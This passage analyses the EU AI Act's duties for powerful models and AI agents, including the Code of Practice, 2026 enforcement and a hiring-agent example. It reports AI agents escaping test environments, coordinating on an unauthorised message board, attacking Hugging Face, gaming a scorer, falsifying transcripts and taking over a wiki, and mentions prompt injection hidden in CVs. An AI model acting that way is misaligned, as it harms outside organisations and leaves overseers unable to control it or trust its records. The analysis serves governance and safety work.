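Article 55 identifies who must act, and the AI Office can check compliance and punish failures. But Article 55, like Article 9 on high-risk systems, doesn't specify how much risk may remain. A provider could find in testing that its model helps somewhat with cyberattacks, add a filter and call the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office would have little basis in the article alone for disagreeing.

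### Loss of control in Recital 110

The preamble is more explicit than Article 55 about what could go wrong. Recital 110 says that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in its life. It lists intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the dangers that "international approaches" had identified. Alignment here means that a model does what people want.

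The list also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It includes discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy as well. The final item is a chain reaction that could affect up to an entire city.

The expert group dropped its section on long-term risks in 2019 because many members found such scenarios unrealistic. Five years later, legislators included loss of control in a recital of a binding law. A recital can't create a duty, but this one makes it hard for a provider to argue that "systemic risk" in Article 55 excludes loss of control.

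### From safety frameworks to the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice provides most of the detail missing from Article 55. Its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, builds on the developers' own safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each framework describes dangerous capabilities and what the company will do if a model acquires them. OpenAI's 2025 version, for instance, sets a threshold at the point where a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats.

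Companies can rewrite these frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 version also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, an exception that Article 55 does not contain.

Under the Code, a signatory first writes a framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. The signatory must then assess four risks for every model with systemic risk. The illustrations in the right-hand column of the table are not from the Code.

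| Risk | What it covers | What an evaluation might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents much easier or more harmful | Whether novices plan better with the model than with a search engine |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Whether the model disables a monitor that slows its work |
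| Cyber offence | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Whether the model can break into a copy of a company's network |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers | How far conversations with the model shift participants' views |

The choice of these four was controversial. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), negotiators of the AI Act complained to Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen that the draft had made assessing many risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary". They said they had never intended this.

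The final Code partly meets their objection. Signatories must follow a process to identify other systemic risks, considering types such as risks to fundamental rights, democratic processes and non-human welfare. But each company decides which of these are systemic for its model, while it can't leave out the original four.

#### Risk tiers

Before release, the company must define tiers for each of the four risks, normally in terms of what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, and the framework must describe the safeguards for each tier. The company also estimates when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.

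Suppose a developer measures the share of simulated network attacks that its model completes. These tiers are invented:

| Share of attacks completed | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | Ordinary filters |
| 10% to under 50% | Monitoring of suspicious users |
| 50% or more | Access only for vetted security professionals |

The model completes 44%. The Code requires a safety margin because a test may underestimate what a model can do. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the developer treats the result as 54% and restricts access. With a margin of 5 points, it treats the result as 49% and can release the model widely. The Code doesn't set the tiers or the size of the margin, so the developer chooses both. The software company also chose its own limit on unfair rejections, but here the AI Office sees the choice and can challenge it.

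#### Evaluations and outside evaluators

The company runs lighter tests at set points during development and a full assessment before release. Because a weak test could make a dangerous model look safe, the testers must try hard to draw out the model's abilities, for example by giving it tools and several attempts.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first covers models that are at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The second applies if the company can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. This second exception is understandable, since few organisations can do this work, but a company that offers evaluators poor conditions might qualify for it more easily.

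If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards or restrict, delay or withdraw the model. When it releases the model, it gives the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It must update the report when the risk changes. The report gives inspectors better evidence than a general promise to develop AI safely.

#### Who is responsible inside the company

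The Code's eighth commitment concerns the company's own organisation. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of this commitment, companies must assign four responsibilities:

- **Risk oversight**, for example by a committee of the board.
- **Risk ownership**, for example by the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring**, for example by a chief risk officer.
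- **Risk assurance**, for example by the head of internal audit.

The people with these responsibilities must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company must promote a healthy risk culture. If the head of research both decided to release a model and audited that decision, nobody independent would check it.

#### Reporting incidents

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

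| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Authorities still depend on the company to recognise an incident and report it. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an incident in May 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

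### Who has signed

The first signatories of the Code in summer 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, saying that other parts of the rules would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. In August 2026 Bertuzzi still described Meta as the notable exception among leading Western developers. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

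Meta refused to sign the Code, but Article 55 still applies to it. A provider that doesn't follow the Code has to show the Commission that it meets its duties by other adequate means. xAI signed only the chapter most relevant to catastrophic risk, so it must do the same for transparency and copyright.

### Why there is no harmonised standard

Article 55 allows providers to rely on the Code until a harmonised standard appears. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had not requested one by October 2026 and pointed to the Code as a comparable practical tool.

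The Commission has reason to hold back. Researchers still disagree about how to test for loss of control, and JTC 21 has spent years on standards for more familiar subjects such as data quality. A standard that required today's tests could soon be out of date, and a new generation of models could appear before the vote on it.

In exchange, signatories accept some legal uncertainty, because only harmonised standards provide a presumption of conformity, as the European Commission explains. A developer that has followed the Code can present its tests as evidence, but the AI Office doesn't have to presume they were sufficient.

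Signing the Code still gives a company and the AI Office an agreed way to discuss compliance, and the Commission must take the company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The public may be better off without a presumption of conformity, since developers have so much freedom to set their own risk tiers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Providers of models on the market before that date generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

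Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, require safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and can use its formal powers when dialogue isn't enough.

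The AI Office has used the mildest of those powers, which is to request information. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. These covered protection against security threats, independent testing and monitoring after release.

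Pressure increased after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside organisations in the summer. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as an extreme option (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the Commission held a special meeting of its 60-member panel of independent scientists. The meeting covered loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

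OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews, the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

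*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal proceedings could follow in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers, and the Office may have made progress that isn't public. But it is small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The US government may also treat a fine on an American developer as an attack on US business.

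Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which Pour Demain and two other organisations argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. In the network-attack example, if the developer reports 34% instead of 44%, it can release the model widely even with the larger margin, and the AI Office would have to repeat the test to discover that the figure was wrong.

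### Military and national-security uses

Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Failures in these uses could arguably do the most damage. Armed forces have strong reasons to give AI control over weapons or cyber operations before an enemy does, and a mistake could escalate a conflict. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faults.

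In the preamble, legislators justified excluding military AI on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force. This convincingly explains why the exclusion is in an EU law on products, but it offers little reassurance about the danger itself, because no comparable system of evaluations and incident reports applies to military AI across the EU.

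The AI Act's military exclusion covers AI systems rather than the models they are built on, so a developer that sells the same model to civilian customers and an army must still meet Article 55 for that model. A model built only for an army would probably fall outside the rules altogether.

### Research before release

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2 also excludes testing and development before release. In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the commentator Zhang Ying called this a loophole for the kind of model that attacked outside organisations in 2026. Dangerous abilities first appear during training and testing. If a model can escape or be stolen at that stage, duties that begin at release come too late.

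The Commission told Soares that providers must manage a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Two provisions support this reading. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development, and providers must notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will cross the threshold. Both provisions would make little sense if providers had no obligations until release.

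A Commission official gave a narrower account, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which cites Euronews. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the EU market. This is hard to reconcile with duties that start at pre-training, which would require a developer to secure its test environment in advance. Under the official's account, developers would not have to comply until the damage had already begun.

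Lawyers have not settled whether the Act covers unreleased models. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, which makes it difficult to apply to such models. The Commission has the better case when the developer later releases the model, since the model's risks include those from its development. Its case is weaker for an experimental model that never goes on sale, because a break-in does not clearly count as placing a product on the market.

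The exclusion also protects universities and safety researchers, who need to build and test risky models to understand them. Paperwork for every experiment would slow them down. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, argued for clearer rules and dissuasive fines rather than a ban on research. Legislators could keep the exclusion for small experiments and still require secure test environments for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

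### Models used only inside the company

A developer may also finish a model and keep it for its own staff. Under Recital 97, the rules for general-purpose models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

The EU rules could leave out a company's most powerful model while the company is using it only internally. Developers use AI to write code and do research, so an internal model could help design its successor for months before regulators learned much about either. A misaligned model might sabotage safety tests or insert flaws into its successor. Outside evaluators would see only the version the company eventually sold.

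The exception in Recital 97 of the AI Act for models used only internally is arguably narrow. It applies only if the model is not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and does not affect people's rights. A model that writes code for a commercial chatbot may well be essential to that service, and a model that breaks into someone's computer affects that person's rights. Once the company releases a successor, its risk assessment of that model must cover risks from development, which could include interference by the older model.

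That reply is reasonable for companies that release products regularly, but it leaves regulators dependent on the next release. A developer in California that ran a model only on American servers and sold nothing based on it in the EU could argue that the Act didn't apply to it. According to Huxiu, some US states have approached the problem more directly, with laws under which companies assess risks from internal use.

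## Can these duties govern AI agents that act on their own?

Legislators built the AI Act on EU product safety law, which also covers toys, radios and pressure vessels. Under that law, a manufacturer finishes a product, states what it is for, makes sure it passes an assessment and sells it. For high-risk AI, Article 14 also requires human oversight while the system is in use.

An AI agent fits this model poorly. It may behave differently in June than in January because it stores notes from earlier tasks. Its users can give it jobs that the provider never listed, and it can take hundreds of steps in the time a person needs to check one.

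In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) examined what the Act, the Code of Practice, other EU laws and the draft technical standards require of companies that sell agents. Most of the draft standards were confidential, so they inferred from the Act what a standard would have to contain.

### What the Act already covers

The Act doesn't define agents, but its definition of an AI system is broad. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission's online answer for companies, says the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The company that sells an agent is therefore responsible for the system, and the developer of the language model inside it is responsible for the model. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk.

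Nannini and colleagues agree that the Act covers agents. They argue that legislators deliberately regulated AI systems in general to avoid having to update the definitions with every new design. As with other AI systems, the duties that apply to an agent depend mainly on what people use it for.

This makes an agent's stated purpose very important, but a general office assistant barely has one. If a recruiter asks such an assistant to rank CVs, the recruitment agency may have changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one. Under Article 25, the agency would then become the provider and need a conformity assessment for software it didn't build. Nannini and colleagues advise companies that sell general-purpose agents to block high-risk uses, by contract and by technical means, or to design for the strictest rules that foreseeable uses would trigger.

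The rules also leave a gap for agents that aren't high-risk. According to Nannini and colleagues, general product safety law probably doesn't cover software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, protects users against attackers but not against harm from a product's normal operation. A company could therefore sell, without a prior safety check, a personal assistant that sometimes deletes its owner's photos by mistake. The owner might get compensation under revised liability rules that take effect in late 2026.

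### A hiring agent's working day

Suppose the software company turns its ranking tool into an agent that can read a mailbox, chat with applicants, send emails and book interviews. The recruitment agency uses it in early 2028, when the high-risk duties apply. The details are invented, but most of the agent's tasks match those of the recruitment agent that Nannini and colleagues describe.

| Time | What the agent does | Main duties | Main difficulty |
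|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Reads and ranks 300 applications | The company manages risks, data quality, accuracy and security; the agency tells applicants about the system | An applicant can hide instructions to the agent in a CV |
| 10:30 | Questions 60 applicants by chat | The company ensures that they know they are dealing with AI | Little, since a clear notice is enough |
| 12:00 | Looks up applicants' social media accounts, although nobody asked it to | The company foresees and limits risks; the agency needs a legal basis for using the data | The company has to anticipate how the agent might combine its tools |
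| 14:00 | Emails 200 rejections | Human oversight; GDPR limits on decisions made solely by automated means | Nobody can recall an email that an applicant has read |
| 16:00 | Arranges interviews with an employer's managers | The company ensures that people who deal directly with the agent know it is AI | The managers never chose to use it |
| 18:00 | Saves notes on which applicants the recruiters preferred | Logs, monitoring after the sale and GDPR limits on storage | Wednesday's ranking may differ from the one the company assessed |

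Human oversight is hardest when the agent sends rejection emails. Nannini and colleagues distinguish between reviewing actions afterwards, intervening while they happen, and monitoring the system continuously. They argue that a later review isn't enough if an action is irreversible and would leave an unacceptable risk. A provider could reasonably put rejection emails in this category, because a wrongly rejected applicant may never learn of the mistake.

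A recruiter can't approve everything the agent does. If the agent takes 12 steps per application, it takes 3,600 in the day, and approving each one in ten seconds would take ten hours. The company could instead hold only the rejections for review. Checking 200 rejections would still take four hours at 72 seconds each, the time per application in the earlier example, but the agent could book interviews in the meantime, since these don't depend on the rejections. Nannini and colleagues recommend this kind of selective pause so that employers aren't tempted to reduce oversight to save time.

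Security at nine o'clock depends on what the agent can do. The company could instruct it never to delete emails, but the model might fail to follow the instruction, or a hidden message in a CV might override it. Nannini and colleagues don't count such an instruction as a security control. The software connecting the agent to the mailbox should offer no way to delete anything. The company could also prevent the search at noon by giving the agent no general web access.

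The recruiter also needs a reliable account of what happened. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and others in which some deployed agents reported finishing tasks when the computer system's state showed they had not. The agency should therefore check the mail server's own records rather than rely on the agent's summary of what it sent.

### When changed behaviour needs a new assessment

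Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after the sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change triggers a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues apply this definition to three kinds of change.

The first assessment covers an agent's ordinary adaptation, as long as the provider tested and documented this behaviour. For example, an agent may choose between tools on a documented list, look up documents or adjust to what a user said earlier in the same session.

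Continued training after the sale may count, for example if the hiring agent adjusts its underlying model using recruiters' decisions and the company did not plan for this in the first assessment.

Drift is the hardest kind of change to classify. An agent's behaviour can shift gradually, without any update from the provider, as it accumulates memories or finds new ways to combine its tools. For example, suppose the company regularly tests the hiring agent on the same 200 applications from qualified people aged 55 or over, with a limit of 15% on wrongful rejections:

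| Time since the assessment | Qualified older applicants rejected |
|---|---|
| 0 months | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| 1 month | 22 of 200 (11%) |
| 3 months | 28 of 200 (14%) |
| 6 months | 38 of 200 (19%) |

The agent crossed the limit sometime after the third month, although the company had made no changes. The cause might be the agent's notes on recruiters' preferences, its new habit of searching the web, or partly chance. If the company saved the agent's memory, tools and rules at each stage, it could rerun the test with the old memory and see whether the rate fell back to 10%. Without those saved versions, it would struggle to tell drift from normal variation.

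Nannini and colleagues therefore think providers must be able to trace drift. They recommend saving versions of the agent's state at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and setting thresholds that trigger a review. The provider also needs a written procedure for deciding whether a change is a substantial modification.

The older product rules help little here. The Commission's general guide to EU product law treats a software change as substantial if three things are true: it alters the product's functions or performance in a way the manufacturer didn't anticipate, it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service. This test works for a software update, but the hiring agent's behavior drifts while it stays at the same agency, and nobody supplies it or puts it into service again. Nannini and colleagues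 call this mismatch "the deepest structural tension" in the current framework.

The paper concludes that a company can't lawfully sell a high-risk agent whose behavior drifts in ways that can't be traced. If the company can't tell whether the agent still behaves as it did when assessed, it can't show that it meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logs and monitoring after the sale. The paper also acknowledges that researchers lack mature methods for testing agents, especially several agents working together. The law would therefore amount to a temporary ban on some designs.

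The argument is largely convincing, but Nannini and colleagues were wrong to write in April 2026 that the requirements were already binding. Those for hiring systems start only in December 2027. Until then, the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't stop anyone from selling a hiring agent that drifts. An agent already on the market by that date might remain exempt under the rule for older systems, since gradual drift is arguably not a change in design.

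A provider could also object that it needs to detect drift but not explain it. Weekly tests might show that an agent still stays within its limits even if nobody knows why its behaviour varies. That is a fair defence for a narrow agent with good tests, but a much weaker one for an agent that can use dozens of tools in new combinations, because a fixed test set won't include most of those combinations.

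### Agents that avoid oversight

Drift could also affect the safeguards. Nannini and colleagues point out that language models learn from text with many examples of people and organisations evading supervision. Developers then often train models by reward, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If avoiding a check sometimes raises the score, training may reinforce that behaviour, and the model may repeat it even when told not to.

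An agent trained by reward won't necessarily avoid oversight, but the risk means that a provider can't satisfy Article 14 just by telling the agent to obey its overseer. Nannini and colleagues want limits that work whether or not the agent follows instructions, such as an email system that blocks a rejection until a recruiter has approved it.

The European Commission has not yet given companies similarly practical advice.

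### Standards and guidance for agents

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, concluded that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents", as Nannini and colleagues report. Their own review offers some support for this conclusion. Security researchers published detailed lists of attacks on agents too late for the working drafts on cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues also criticise ISO/IEC 42105, the international guidance on human oversight, for assuming that a system presents separate outputs to a human reviewer, which doesn't describe a group of agents that pass tasks to one another.

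The opposing view is that agents need no special rules because duties written for any technology already cover them. The draft standards offer some support for this view too. According to Nannini and colleagues, the risk management draft requires providers to take a system's autonomy into account. The public table of contents of the human oversight draft has a heading for cases where real-time intervention isn't technically feasible. And a company can restrict an agent's access to email without a new law.

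Both views can be right, because a law can cover agents without telling a provider how to comply. The disagreement matters most for drift and for groups of agents. If researchers can't yet measure these reliably, JTC 21 can't solve the problem just by mentioning agents in a standard.

As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, according to Nannini and colleagues. But by 12 May, the Commission had updated its online answer to confirm that the Act covers agents, according to the law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). In July, the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on Article 50, which covers telling people about AI. Mishcon de Reya notes that these guidelines contain specific wording on agents.

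The guidelines help with the hiring agent's chats at half past ten but not with its drift. In the same online answer, the European Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". It points companies to the Act's bans on harmful manipulation, which may require safeguards in an agent's design. It also mentions a call for tenders that includes testing agents' safety. The Commission also planned guidelines on the high-risk requirements for 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. These could explain how to apply the requirements to agents.

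The Spanish data protection authority was more specific. On 18 February 2026 it published 71 pages on agents and the GDPR, which Nannini and colleagues describe as the first guidance by an EU data protection authority to focus on how agents work rather than only on what they produce. It contains three main points:

- An organisation that deploys an agent and decides why and how it uses personal data remains responsible, however independently the agent acts.
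- Organisations should keep an agent's memories of different users and tasks separate, limit how long they store them, and be able to erase them.
- Without human oversight, an agent should not combine all three of the following: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data, and taking actions that affect people.

Under the third point, known as the "rule of 2", an unsupervised agent may have at most two of the three properties. The hiring agent has all three when it reads strangers' CVs, uses their personal data and sends rejections, so a person should oversee it. Alternatively, the company could split the work so that the part that reads CVs can't send emails.

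This guidance is useful now because the GDPR already applies, while the high-risk duties for hiring are a year away. But it concerns personal data, so it would not help much with an agent that damages a company's servers.

### The July 2026 break-in as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models escaped their isolated environments and reached the internet.

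The nonprofit evaluator METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had shared an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable, so the numbers are approximate.

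OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a similar account but puts more emphasis on agents searching for solutions online. It found that the agents had worked to pass a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't perform. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The main model involved was for internal research, and OpenAI did not intend to release it.

The table shows which EU duties could have applied.

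| Duty | Who would have to act? | Did it apply in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Manage systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents (Article 55) | OpenAI, as a model provider | Disputed for the unreleased model |
| Human oversight, logs and other high-risk requirements | The provider and deployer of a high-risk system | No; these had not started, and a hacking test isn't a listed use |
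| Report a breach of personal data (GDPR) | Hugging Face, and possibly OpenAI | Only if the breach involved personal data covered by EU law |

Hugging Face had no duties under the AI Act simply because it was the victim.

Lawyers disagree about Article 55 because of the exemption for research and testing before release. Küsters argued in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) took the opposite view in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but warned that companies might not have to report future incidents. OpenAI did inform the AI Office, but the legal question still matters for a company that would prefer not to report.

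OpenAI says that agents running a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the incident by copying private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If that model was already on the EU market, OpenAI could not easily claim an exemption on the grounds that the incident involved only unreleased AI.

If the reporting duty applied, OpenAI would have had five days under the Code of Practice to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so the deadline would have been 25 July. The AI Office could not yet have enforced that deadline, because its powers began on 2 August.

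It is less clear that the duties would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had put limits outside the model, as Nannini and colleagues recommend, but the agents found weaknesses in a service that their separate environments shared. Better-enforced security duties might have fixed some of these weaknesses. Nannini and colleagues' concern about training by reward looks justified. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the test.

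Oversight also failed within the organisation. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July. Requiring a person to watch the agent would not have helped unless the warning reached someone with the authority to stop the tests.

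Logs were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An agent's provider therefore needs records that the agent can't alter, or it may be unable to trace drift.

Another case in 2026 exposed a gap in the reporting rules. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI later sent the Commission a report, but the Commission would not say when.

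Nobody has shown that the agents on the wiki caused measurable harm. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), requires a consequence such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights law. A company may therefore have no clear duty to report agents that escape its control but cause no serious harm. The Commission could ask providers to report every escape from a test environment, which would give the AI Office a warning before an agent caused serious harm.

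## Does the human-centric framing sideline or support concern about catastrophic risk?

When the EU promised human-centric AI, it was thinking mostly of people whom an AI system might treat badly, such as job or loan applicants. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did a different kind of harm. Critics think the EU's focus drew attention away from catastrophic risk. Defenders reply that the promise led to the law and the regulator that the EU now uses against that risk. Others think the phrase made little difference, because new capabilities and lobbying determined what legislators added.

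### The case that it sidelines catastrophic risk

The AI Act's high-risk rules start from a use, such as hiring, and the people it might harm. This approach works for a tool that ranks job applicants, but it works badly for a general-purpose model that someone could misuse to build a weapon.

The draft standard on risk management follows the same pattern. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*, the provider begins by identifying the hazards of its own system. Health is one of the subjects the draft covers, so the wording could include a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, but a company that sells hiring software has little reason to look for that kind of hazard.

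Critics can also object to the Act's reliance on human overseers for high-risk systems, since overseers often fail to catch errors even in simple experiments. A regulator that relies on a stop button may invest too little in secure test environments and other limits that work without anyone watching. An institution with ethics guidelines, an oversight article and a certificate can also appear to have dealt with safety when it has addressed only the more familiar part of it.

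Some people have openly asked for present harms to come first. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, quotes the editors as saying, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

The best evidence for this case is the early history. The expert group removed its section on long-term risks in 2019, and the Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. But the group's 2018 draft had included both that section and the human-centric approach. As far as the public record shows, the group cut the section mainly because many members found the scenarios unrealistic. People who think superintelligence is science fiction would probably have cut it whatever slogan the document used.

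The Digital Omnibus is stronger evidence that the framing does not sideline catastrophic risk. In 2026 legislators postponed the duties for hiring systems by 16 months but did not change the start dates for general-purpose models. If the framing had firmly prioritized harms to identifiable people, legislators would probably have been more reluctant to delay the hiring protections.

The division of effort seems to give the critics more support. Hallensleben (2025), in *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations*, counted about 200 experts working directly in JTC 21, which he chairs, and more than 1,000 at national level. All of them work on standards for AI systems rather than on the duties for the most capable models. The AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. However, most of the standards experts are sent by companies and other organisations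 for their own reasons, and few could move to testing models for loss of control. A large committee also isn't always an advantage. The AI Office directed the drafting of the Code of Practice through a separate process that finished in July 2025, while most of JTC 21's standards are still unfinished.

It is harder to show that the framing has made officials complacent. Critics worry about assurances like the Commission's that the Act already covers AI agents, because a regulator that considers a problem covered has less reason to ask for new powers. But the Commission also mentioned recalls in September 2026 and called its scientists together to discuss loss of control.

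### Does concern about one kind of risk crowd out the other?

The sidelining argument assumes that attention is limited, so concern about biased software leaves less for catastrophe. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for competition in the opposite direction. They examined the common complaint that talk of human extinction distracts the public from discrimination, misinformation and job losses.

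The study consisted of three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom. Three treatment groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms and the third only about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

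Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. Compared with the control group, the existential headlines had these effects:

| Rating | Effect of existential-risk headlines |
|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Up 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third |
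| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Up 0.18 on the same scale in the first; up 0.12 in the third, but not significant after correction for multiple tests |
| Impact of immediate harms | Down 0.42 on a ten-point scale in the second, just short of significance after correction; no significant effect in the third |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Up 0.36 on a ten-point scale in the second, but not significant after correction; no effect in the third |

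Only the fall in perceived impact suggested distraction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded that people can discuss long-term dangers without becoming less alert to present ones.

The experiments don't show whether a focus on present harms reduces concern about catastrophe, as critics of the human-centric framing allege. That effect could differ from the effect of focusing on catastrophe. The startling idea of extinction might raise worry about AI in general, whereas a story about a biased hiring tool might make AI seem like a problem that ordinary rules can solve. The public data could help test this, because one group read only about immediate harms. Researchers could test it better by describing the same law to some people as human-centric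 and to others as protection against catastrophe, then asking both groups how strictly it should regulate the most capable models.

Public concern is also a poor measure of political attention. A survey participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but negotiators have only so many meetings and an agency has only so many inspectors. The two risks could therefore compete for a ministry's attention even if public concern about one does not reduce concern about the other.

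### The case that it supports work on catastrophic risk

Defenders of the framing start from the point that both camps want to keep people in control of AI. Even laws that don't use the phrase "human-centric" link catastrophic risk to human control. California's 2025 definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The EU's Code of Practice lists loss of control as one of its four mandatory risks.

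However, the shared terms cover rather different tasks. A recruiter who oversees a ranking tool judges one recommendation at a time, whereas a developer that wants to keep control of a model must be able to shut it down, stop it from copying itself and detect concealed behavior. Good rules for recruiters do little to prepare developers for this, although both need reliable logs and the authority to stop a system.

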